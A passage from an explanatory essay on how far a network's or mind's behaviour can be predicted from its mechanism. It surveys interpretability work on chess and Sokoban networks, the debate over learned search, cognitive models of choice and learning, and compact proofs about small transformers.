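- They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to predict where the follow-up would land. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

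These tests are good evidence of look-ahead on hard puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm, and they followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several lines, and that its look-ahead varies a great deal with the position.

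None of this lets us predict Leela's moves with little computation. The probe starts from the move the network chose and predicts what comes later, so someone has to run the network first.

We also can't infer from the look-ahead whether Leela will use the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) removes the contributions of later layers to work out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. It reports 8,648 hard puzzles where the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output, compared with 23,601 puzzles that met the same standard of difficulty and that the network solved. Repeating the tests for look-ahead on these "forgotten" puzzles gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects.

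About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers give increasing weight to safe play. To test whether this causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduces the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's moves. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so favoring safe play is sometimes useful.

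The training objective doesn't reward these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. The full engine also finds the correct moves given enough search time. Its move therefore depends on how long it searches, as in the example with the queen and the pawn.

The paper's title claims slightly too much, because the late layers are as much a part of Leela's algorithm as the look-ahead. A complete account of the algorithm would include the step that overrides the correct move, and would determine every output. The experiments show only that the network's choice can't be predicted from one component, even when that component is real and affects the output. Sandmann and colleagues don't yet know how the network implements its bias toward safe moves.

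### Planning in a Sokoban network

Researchers have described the mechanism in more detail for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner is stuck. The networks in these studies are recurrent, meaning they apply the same weights repeatedly. They run through their three layers three times before each move. They learned by trial and error, without being given a model of how the boxes move.

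In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes change when one turns out to be blocked.

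To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

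| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved when the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting. During training, the network began to solve more levels when given such a pause at about the same time as the plans appeared.

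Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design and found that probes were unnecessary. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In many of them, a high activation on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. The network builds a plan in four steps:

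1. It activates squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends each path one square at a time. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning.
3. It puts negative values at obstacles. The same weights that extend a path carry these values back along it, which erases the route and lets another take its place.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

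Parts of the plan are carried by 59 channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what those channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The groups differ in size, but erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

According to this account, the network takes whichever route connects first, which is usually a short one. It does not compare the lengths of routes, even though each move incurs a small penalty during training. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to construct a case where the network takes the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer plans stable and let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. Someone who had only watched the network play ordinary levels would have had little reason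 to expect either result.

But the account doesn't give the moves for a new level. To find them, we would have to extend the paths, erase the blocked ones and settle the conflicts, which is what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues can predict the network's later moves from its channels, but only after running it to get the activations. They also found no clear role for 21 of the channels. The goal "solve the level" doesn't reliably describe the behaviour either. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Unless all such problems have fast solutions, which researchers doubt, any fast solver must fail on some large boards, and we can't tell which from the goal.

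### Whether a preference for simplicity favours search

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives a reason to expect search inside trained networks. Some tasks need a complicated policy, but training tends to favour simple algorithms. A search procedure with a goal is a compressed version of the policy it produces, so training should favour search. This argument depends on the policy being much longer than the search procedure, since otherwise search would save little space.

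johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, explains why training might prefer short programs. If a policy depends on only a few of a network's weights, the others can take many values without changing it. More settings of the weights then give that policy, so training is more likely to find one of them. The post also answers the objection that trying out complete plans is too slow. A route-finder can get from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to places in between, and use straight-line distance to decide which to try first. Because it can use the same procedure for every part of the journey, the program stays short.

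Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that short programs can be very slow. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles the list until it is in order. A network's architecture fixes how much computation it can do, and training selects for weights that make the best use of that computation. Every move the network tries uses computation that could have gone into better rules for choosing a move directly. Vendrov also argues that training favours small weights rather than short programs. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that the two preferences may be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter a great deal if true.

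Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. After reading johnswentworth, he also accepted that recurrent networks have a stronger bias towards search, because they can apply one procedure to many subproblems. The Sokoban networks fit both exceptions. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network. Leela's network isn't recurrent either, and it combines look-ahead with general heuristics for good moves, as we might expect if computation is limited. We can't infer how often training produces search elsewhere from these few networks, all trained on games that reward planning.

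If training does favour search because it is short, the resulting networks may be harder to predict. Vendrov points to the "hideous, unpredictable complexity" of simple programs such as the Collatz rule and Rule 110. He speculates that a large collection of learned rules could be more predictable, in the sense that matters for safety, than a short search program. The queen-and-pawn example supports his worry about search, since each extra half-move of depth reversed the program's choice. But learned rules can be hard to predict too. Sandmann and colleagues had to run Leela on thousands of puzzles to find out where its preference for safe moves goes wrong, even though that preference sounds predictable.

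## Cognitive models: simple processes and complicated behaviour

Psychologists usually can't see the process that produces behaviour, so they try to infer it from what a person or an animal does. This made the gap between simple processes and complicated behaviour a problem for them long before there were large neural networks to study.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, gave the classic example in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant crosses a beach on a winding path. Simon argued that the path's complexity comes mostly from the beach, because the ant is only heading roughly for home and going round obstacles. He suggested that people are also quite simple, and that the complexity of their behaviour over time largely reflects their surroundings.

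Suppose an ant crosses a beach divided into a grid. It steps east if the square to the east is clear and north if a pebble blocks that square. (Pebbles never block both the east and north squares.) Its policy depends only on whether the east square is clear, so the policy is as short to describe as the rule. Its path also depends on where the pebbles are. We know from the rule alone that the ant never goes south or west, and that its distance north equals the number of times a pebble blocked it. But we may have to trace the whole walk on a map of the pebbles to find out where the ant will be after 1,000 steps. So whether the ant's behaviour has a short description depends on whether we mean its policy or its path.

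In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple machines and described how they would behave. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor speeds up one motor. If each sensor is wired to the motor on the same side, the motor nearer a lamp turns faster and steers the vehicle away. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. An observer might call the first version timid and the second aggressive, although they differ only in which motor each sensor is connected to.

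Braitenberg claimed that inventing a machine like this is easier than inferring its design from its behaviour, and that people who try to infer the design tend to overestimate its complexity. Inferring it is harder because an observer has to rule out every other design that would behave the same way, while an inventor needs only one that works.

### Problems that may have no clean theory

In his 1977 paper on artificial intelligence, Marr asked whether every ability of the mind has a simple theory. Some problems have a Type 1 theory, which describes them at his top level, independently of any procedure. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, because many processes acting together solve them and their "interaction is its own simplest description". He thought of the two types as ends of a spectrum.

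Marr's main candidate for a Type 2 theory was protein folding. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. At any moment only a few of the forces between its parts are decisive, but most are at some stage. A simplified theory has to leave some of these forces out, so it will probably fail. In 1977 the most promising approach was to simulate the whole chain, with its random jostling, until it settled into a stable shape.

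Marr suspected that the grammar of English might be similar. Speakers have to turn a structure with several dimensions into a single string of words, and listeners have to recover the structure. The rules of syntax may just be convenient conventions for doing this. If so, a general theory of syntax would only approximate what the many separate processes do. Marr compared it to Béla Julesz's theory that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if certain simple statistics of the textures differ. Its predictions were usually correct, but Julesz himself found exceptions, and Marr thought the true explanation might be a messy collection of grouping processes. A short description can therefore fit most of a system's behaviour without showing how the system works.

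Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. A large working program may hide the key to a simple theory under many small programming decisions. But he also thought it would be a mistake to give up on a problem just because its solution looks untidy.

Protein folding is more predictable than Marr's example suggests. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids. The version that made the breakthrough in 2020 compares the protein with related proteins in other species instead of simulating the chain as it folds. The comparison helps because parts that change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape.

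So we can often predict the result of those interactions without simulating them. But AlphaFold has tens of millions of weights and predicts the final shape without showing how the chain gets there, so it isn't a Type 1 theory either. Christian Anfinsen gave a short statement of what the chain "computes" in 1973, when he proposed that a small protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Like the goal of winning at chess, this usually determines the answer, but we still have to work out what the answer is.

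### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Systems running the two versions of Euclid's algorithm are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent if one can take a remainder in a single basic step and the other has to subtract repeatedly. A psychologist who wants to know how people think needs a model that is strongly equivalent to a person.

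In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone can't always identify such a model. He was writing about a dispute over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as something like lists of statements. Suppose one model stores information in form A and changes it with a process T. Take any other form B that preserves the same distinctions, so that a translation f turns A into B and can be reversed. A rival model can then store everything in form B and use this process:

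```
T*(b) = f(T(f⁻¹(b)))
```

The rival model translates b into form A, applies T and translates the result back. For example, one model of counting might store a number as tally marks and add a mark for each new object. Its rival might store the numeral 7, turn it into seven marks, add one more and store the numeral 8. The two models always give the same answer.

In replies published in 1979, Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth objected that a rival of this kind succeeds because it contains the original model's process, and that the translations should normally take extra time. Psychologists had long used response times to distinguish between models. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg inferred that people check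 the digits one at a time and go through the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at the match, the time for "yes" answers should rise only half as fast.

But James Townsend later showed that a model that checks all the digits at once can produce the same response times, if each check slows down as the list gets longer. Errors can also reveal a procedure. A pupil who writes 42 − 17 = 35 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, while the correct answer, 25, would reveal very little about the method.

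Response times and errors help because they add to the behaviour a model has to match. If we count the time taken as part of the output, fewer procedures produce the right outputs. Anderson's argument still applies to this larger function, though, if the rival's steps can take whatever time is needed. He concluded that only decisive evidence about the brain could settle the dispute over images. Psychologists prefer models that don't need specially adjusted timings, but that is a judgement about plausibility and doesn't prove a rival wrong.

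### Two rules with short formulas, and one without

Some well-known models of thinking have no size gap at all. Take The Best is a rule for choosing between two options using yes-or-no cues. Suppose four experts have each said whether they recommend two products, and we know how reliable each expert is:

```
for each expert, from most to least reliable:
    if exactly one product has this expert's "yes": choose it and stop
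if no expert separates the products: guess
```

If each product's ratings are written as a row of 1s and 0s, with the most reliable expert first, Take The Best chooses the product whose row is the larger binary number. For example, it chooses 1000 (eight) over 0111 (seven), even though three of the four experts prefer the other product. This works because each binary place is worth more than all the later places combined. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact to write the rule as a sum of the four ratings, weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

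The binary description makes many questions easy to answer. There are 16 possible rows of ratings, and a product rated 1011 (binary for 11) beats 11 of them, loses to four and ties with one. The rule never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because numbers can't be ordered in a circle. With m cues there are 4^m possible pairs of rows, but the description stays just as short.

The delta rule is a simple model of learning from rewards. It keeps an estimate V of how good an action is and, after each reward r, moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

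```
V ← V + α(r − V)
```

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the rewards 1, 0 and 1 take V to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. We can get the same result from a weighted sum in which the latest reward has weight 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the one before that 0.125, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.625. In general, for t rewards:

```
V = (1 − α)^t · V₀ + α · [r_t + (1 − α) · r_(t−1) + (1 − α)² · r_(t−2) + ... ]
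```

This formula tells us how much any past reward matters without replaying the learning.

A small change to the rule makes this formula fail. Many psychologists use two learning rates, one for rewards that are better than expected and one for rewards that are worse, so a reward's weight can depend on the rewards before it. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 100, V starts at 40, and the rates are 0.5 for rewards that are better than expected and 0.1 for those that are worse. If the first reward is 80, V rises to 60, so a second reward of 50 is worse than expected and has a weight of 0.1. If the first reward is 0, V falls to 36, so a second reward of 50 is better than expected and has a weight of 0.5.

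Over t rewards, any of the 2^t sequences of good and bad surprises can occur, because V always stays strictly between 0 and 100 and the next reward can fall on either side of it. Each sequence gives a different weighted sum, so a list of all the sums for 20 rewards would have 1,048,576 entries, although the program is only one line longer. Some facts are still easy to prove from the program. For example, raising any one reward never lowers the final estimate, because each update increases with both the old estimate and the new reward.

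Human learning may depart from the delta rule in other ways too. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for equations that describe human learning and found a nonlinear kind of learning (*Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*).

### Networks with one to four units

Researchers can also start from the choices and use a network to find the function. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar did this with networks of one to four units in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025). Before each choice, a network receives the previous action, its result and whether it earned a reward, then updates its units and gives a probability for each possible action. In the simplest task, an animal chooses between two actions, one of which is more likely to be rewarded until the probabilities switch without warning.

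Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 standard models, including versions of the delta rule, on trials held out from training. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than every standard model that tracked the same number of changing quantities. Two units were enough to predict the choices of two monkeys, and of four rats on a harder task, but four units were needed for 17 mice on the hardest task.

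The networks had an advantage because even those with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with two to ten parameters in a standard model. They also needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the standard models. Participants in the human experiments made only 150 to 200 choices each, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each person. Networks with 5 to 20 units worked best for people.

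A one-unit network's memory is a single number, which determines how strongly it prefers one action to the other. In the simplest task, only four events are possible on a trial, because there are two actions and each is either rewarded or not. Four curves therefore describe the learning rule completely. Each curve shows how one of these events changes the preference from any starting value, and where the preference would settle if the same event kept happening. To find the preference after a particular history of 20 trials, we still have to apply the curves 20 times, once for each trial.

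The curves for one monkey mostly resembled a version of the delta rule, but they were bent, which means the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was. In the two-unit network, when an action earned nothing, its value drifted towards the value of the other action, whereas in standard models it drifts towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

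These networks give us a function in a form small enough to inspect, along with ideas about the procedure. They learned from choices alone, so Anderson's argument applies to them. Networks of the same kind also matched several quite different learning rules in simulated animals. A good fit therefore doesn't identify the procedure, though the shape of the curves can rule out some candidates.

In one case, the curves cast doubt on an earlier inference from behaviour. Researchers had concluded that an artificial agent trained to collect rewards planned ahead using a model of its task, because its choices fit that kind of planning. Ji-An and colleagues trained a similar agent and found that the changes in its preferences resembled such planning much less than they resembled the use of Bayes's rule to update a belief about which option was currently better.

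### Predicting people with a large language model

Binz and colleagues built a far larger model, Centaur, by adding a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They trained the added weights on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave the choices these participants made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training (geometric averages, calculated from the published scores). Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also did well on some kinds of experiment that it hadn't seen.

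Some critics argue that Centaur gets the function wrong. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed crucial task information from the text, and Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. Its success may therefore not depend on understanding the instructions as a participant would. It could be using regularities in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous answer.

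Other critics object that even a perfect fit wouldn't explain how people think. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time by different mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) tested several language models on a task in which people make two choices in a row. It reports that all of them predicted people's choices better than the specialised model, and that the difference between one of them, Llama Maverick, and Centaur was not statistically significant. If models with different training fit about equally well, the fit is poor evidence that any of them works like a person.

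In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that a theory of memory should rule some things out. No serious theory lets people remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict such people if its training data contained them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses in economic games much better than an artificial player's, with 64% accuracy against 35%. This shows that the trained model is specific to human behaviour, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, who are asking why humans behave as they do rather than in some other way.

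The theory might already be in the weights and only need extracting. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) discusses what it could mean for a theory to be hidden in a black box. On one view it describes, an explanation must be something people can query efficiently, which is close to requiring an explicit description. By that standard, Centaur gives only predictions so far. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* describes the next step as finding out which of Centaur's internal patterns correspond to decision processes.

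Predictions can still be valuable. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of human participants to AlphaFold, because researchers could try out experiments on the simulator before running them on people. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find a short model of how people choose between two products rated by four experts. They first prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule is equivalent to multiplying each product's number of positive ratings by 16, adding the binary number used for Take The Best, and choosing the product with the higher total.

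On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the suggested rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. In every choice that the researchers examined because Centaur predicted it well and the rule did not, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict order of the rule's two steps with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score fell to 71.7. The short model then fitted about as well as Centaur, at least on this one small dataset. It gives a formula for people's choices, but people need not calculate a weighted average to make them.

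### Programs that language models write

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched for short models directly. A language model repeatedly edits a program that predicts the next choice from past choices and rewards. Each new version gets a score for how well it predicts real choices, and the best ones become the starting point for further edits. The data came from people, rats and fruit flies doing a similar reward task (862 people, 20 rats and 347 flies, according to a summary by Deep Paper). For each species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models designed by people.

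In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the method to measure the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. Overall, the best programs found by searching only for accuracy predicted choices about as well as neural networks did. But a standard estimate of the effort needed to understand code was, on average, almost 13 times as high for these programs as for the models designed by people.

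They then searched for simpler programs that kept at least half of the improvement over the human-designed models. The simplest ones took about a tenth of the effort of the most accurate programs, and less than the human-designed models. Much of the improvement therefore came from short rules, while matching the neural networks took long, repetitive code that people found hard to interpret. The remaining accuracy may not need a long program, because a better search might find a shorter one.

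The short programs also led to new facts about behaviour. In the human task, people repeatedly chose among four options and received between 1 and 100 points each time. The programs seemed to update the value of the chosen option gradually, as the delta rule does, but they worked just as well if the latest reward replaced the old value. The values of the other options drifted towards an average of recent rewards.

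Together, these two rules predict that a high reward on the last trial makes a person more likely to repeat the choice, while a high reward from the same option a few trials earlier makes them more likely to switch. The newer reward has already replaced the earlier one in that option's value, but the earlier one still raises the average towards which the other options drift. Under the delta rule, both rewards would encourage the person to repeat the choice. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found the predicted pattern in people's choices. In this case, knowing the steps of a program was enough to work out a general fact about its outputs.

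*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, a system in which language models propose competing theories as programs, choose experiments for which the programs make different predictions, run those experiments on people and write a better theory from the results. The researchers first checked whether the system could recover strategies that they had used to simulate choices. In experiments with people, it found that increasing a cue's value affects choices less when the value is already high, and a new experiment confirmed this. But an experiment on choices can distinguish between two programs only if they predict different choices.

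Researchers need evidence from inside the brain to distinguish between programs that always make the same predictions. Kasenberg and colleagues say that their programs are only candidate hypotheses, and suggest looking for brain activity that corresponds to the programs' variables. Earlier models of monkeys choosing between pictures treated the appeal of a new picture as a bonus added to its expected reward. The new programs usually track novelty and reward separately, with novelty fading at its own rate. If monkeys do the same, recordings from their brains should contain separate signals for the two.

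## From mechanism to behaviour in small networks

Psychologists have to guess at the mechanism behind the choices they record, but researchers who study a small neural network can read every weight. If the network has few enough possible inputs, they can also record every output. Small networks are therefore a good test of how much we can learn about behaviour from a known mechanism.

### Addition as rotation

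Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this for whole numbers from 0 to 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training.

The network adds numbers by rotating points on a circle, much as we add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network's circle has 113 positions, and each unit is a turn of w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The steps are:

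```
1. Turn a and b into points on a circle:
      (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb)
2. Add the two angles:
      cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
      sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. Give every possible answer c a score:
      cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc
4. Do this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, add up the five scores for
   each c, and return the c with the highest total
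```

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only if c is the remainder of a + b. So the correct answer gets the highest possible total, 5, and every other answer gets less. The steps compute addition modulo 113 exactly, and "the remainder of a + b" is a far shorter description than the steps.

One value of k would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one position short of a full turn. With all five values, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 out of 5.

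Nanda and colleagues found these steps in the weights. Removing the five values of k reduced the network's performance to chance. The formula in step 3, with a fitted weight for each k, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The formula also does the task slightly better than the network. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the test loss (a measure of error) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

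Knowing the mechanism also helped explain a sudden change in behaviour. The network soon got all its training pairs right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quickly learned nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did using only its five key values of k, and found that the trigonometric mechanism had been growing steadily before the jump. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages, so the measures don't forecast the change. But they also describe an account of grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising mechanisms, which correctly predicted two new kinds of behaviour. In one, a network that has generalised loses the ability to do so, and in the other,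 a network generalises only partly.

### What the first account left out

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, but later researchers found a different algorithm and a gap in the account. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They called this method the pizza algorithm and the original one the clock. The midpoint of the points for a and b has an angle halfway between theirs, and doubling it gives the angle for a + b.

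The two algorithms give the same answers but with different margins. If a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the scores for all answers shrink towards zero. Someone who knows that a network uses the pizza algorithm can therefore predict which pairs will have the narrowest margins, which they couldn't do from the task alone. But the prediction would be partly wrong. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that these networks compensate with extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones.

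Yip and colleagues also objected that earlier accounts treated the network's middle layer as a black box. Researchers knew that this layer doubles the angle because they had run it on every input, but they couldn't say how it did so. The answer involves an integral over φ from −π to π:

```
∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ  =  2/3 · cos w(a+b−c)
```

Each of the layer's 512 units has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve. The rectangles' total area approximates the integral, which is proportional to the score in step 3. Yip and colleagues used this to bound how far the layer's output can be from the ideal, without running the layer on all the pairs.

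McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all the sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Seiller's definition of an algorithm implies that we should expect several correct accounts at different levels of detail. The abstract account covers more networks, including some with up to four layers, but we can't use it to predict which pairs will have narrow margins in a particular network.

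Modular addition is a favourable case for getting from mechanism to behaviour. The tidy algorithm computes a function that already has a name, and the researchers knew which function to look for because they had chosen the task.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove something about its outputs with less computation than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and return a number, and proved that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. A good explanation should let the program run quickly and return a number close to the true accuracy.

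Their networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They trained 151 of them from different starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each is a transformer with a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the different positions in the input. The mechanism has two parts:

- **Attend to larger numbers.** Each time a number goes up by 1, its weight in the average is multiplied by about 3.4. For the input 12, 50, 51, 30, the number 51 gets about 77% of the weight and 50 gets almost all the rest.
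- **Copy them.** Each number the head attends to raises the score of that same number as an answer, so the number with the most weight usually wins.

Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which is true of 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The average network gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, so most of its errors must have some other cause.

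Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. The table gives three of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths | 2^25 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account of attending and copying | 2^21 | 0.702 |

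The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof uses the fact that the head takes an average. To show that the network is right about 10, 20, 51, 30, it is enough to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 10, 10, 51, 30 and 20, 20, 51, 30. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

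The sub-cubic proof doesn't check even these combinations of three numbers. It treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst about their effect on the answer. The guarantee drops to 70%, though the networks are just as accurate. The missing 30 points measure how much the proof has to assume because the explanation doesn't cover it.

### Why small errors compound

A proof must allow for the worst case wherever we don't know how two parts of a network interact. Suppose one part lowers the correct answer's margin by 1 for each unit of the largest number, and another part raises it by the same amount, so the two effects always cancel. If we bound each part separately, we have to add the first part's worst case (−63, when the largest number is 63) to the second's (0, when the largest number is 0), which gives −63. Gross and colleagues used a trick that keeps such linked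 effects together. Without it, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70% to 35%.

The same problem arises with effects that have no known pattern. The rule "attend more to larger numbers" describes the matrix that sets the attention weights very well, since the matrix's main component is about 600 times as large as the next one. But that matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee. The difference between the worst and typical cases grows quickly with the number of errors. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 can total 100, but if their signs are random, the total is usually around 10.

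Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up. They suggest that future work could settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, had looked for such an estimate for a similar network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the method of proof to a harder task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had given conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful guarantee. A new explanation that combined the two gave a proof three times as fast as brute force, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proofs showed that the earlier explanations were incomplete, although both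 had experimental support.

These proofs all required people to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could in principle build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activations into simpler features across many layers. The method gives useful bounds for some individual layers of small language models, but for a whole model the errors are still too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

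### A network with ten parameters

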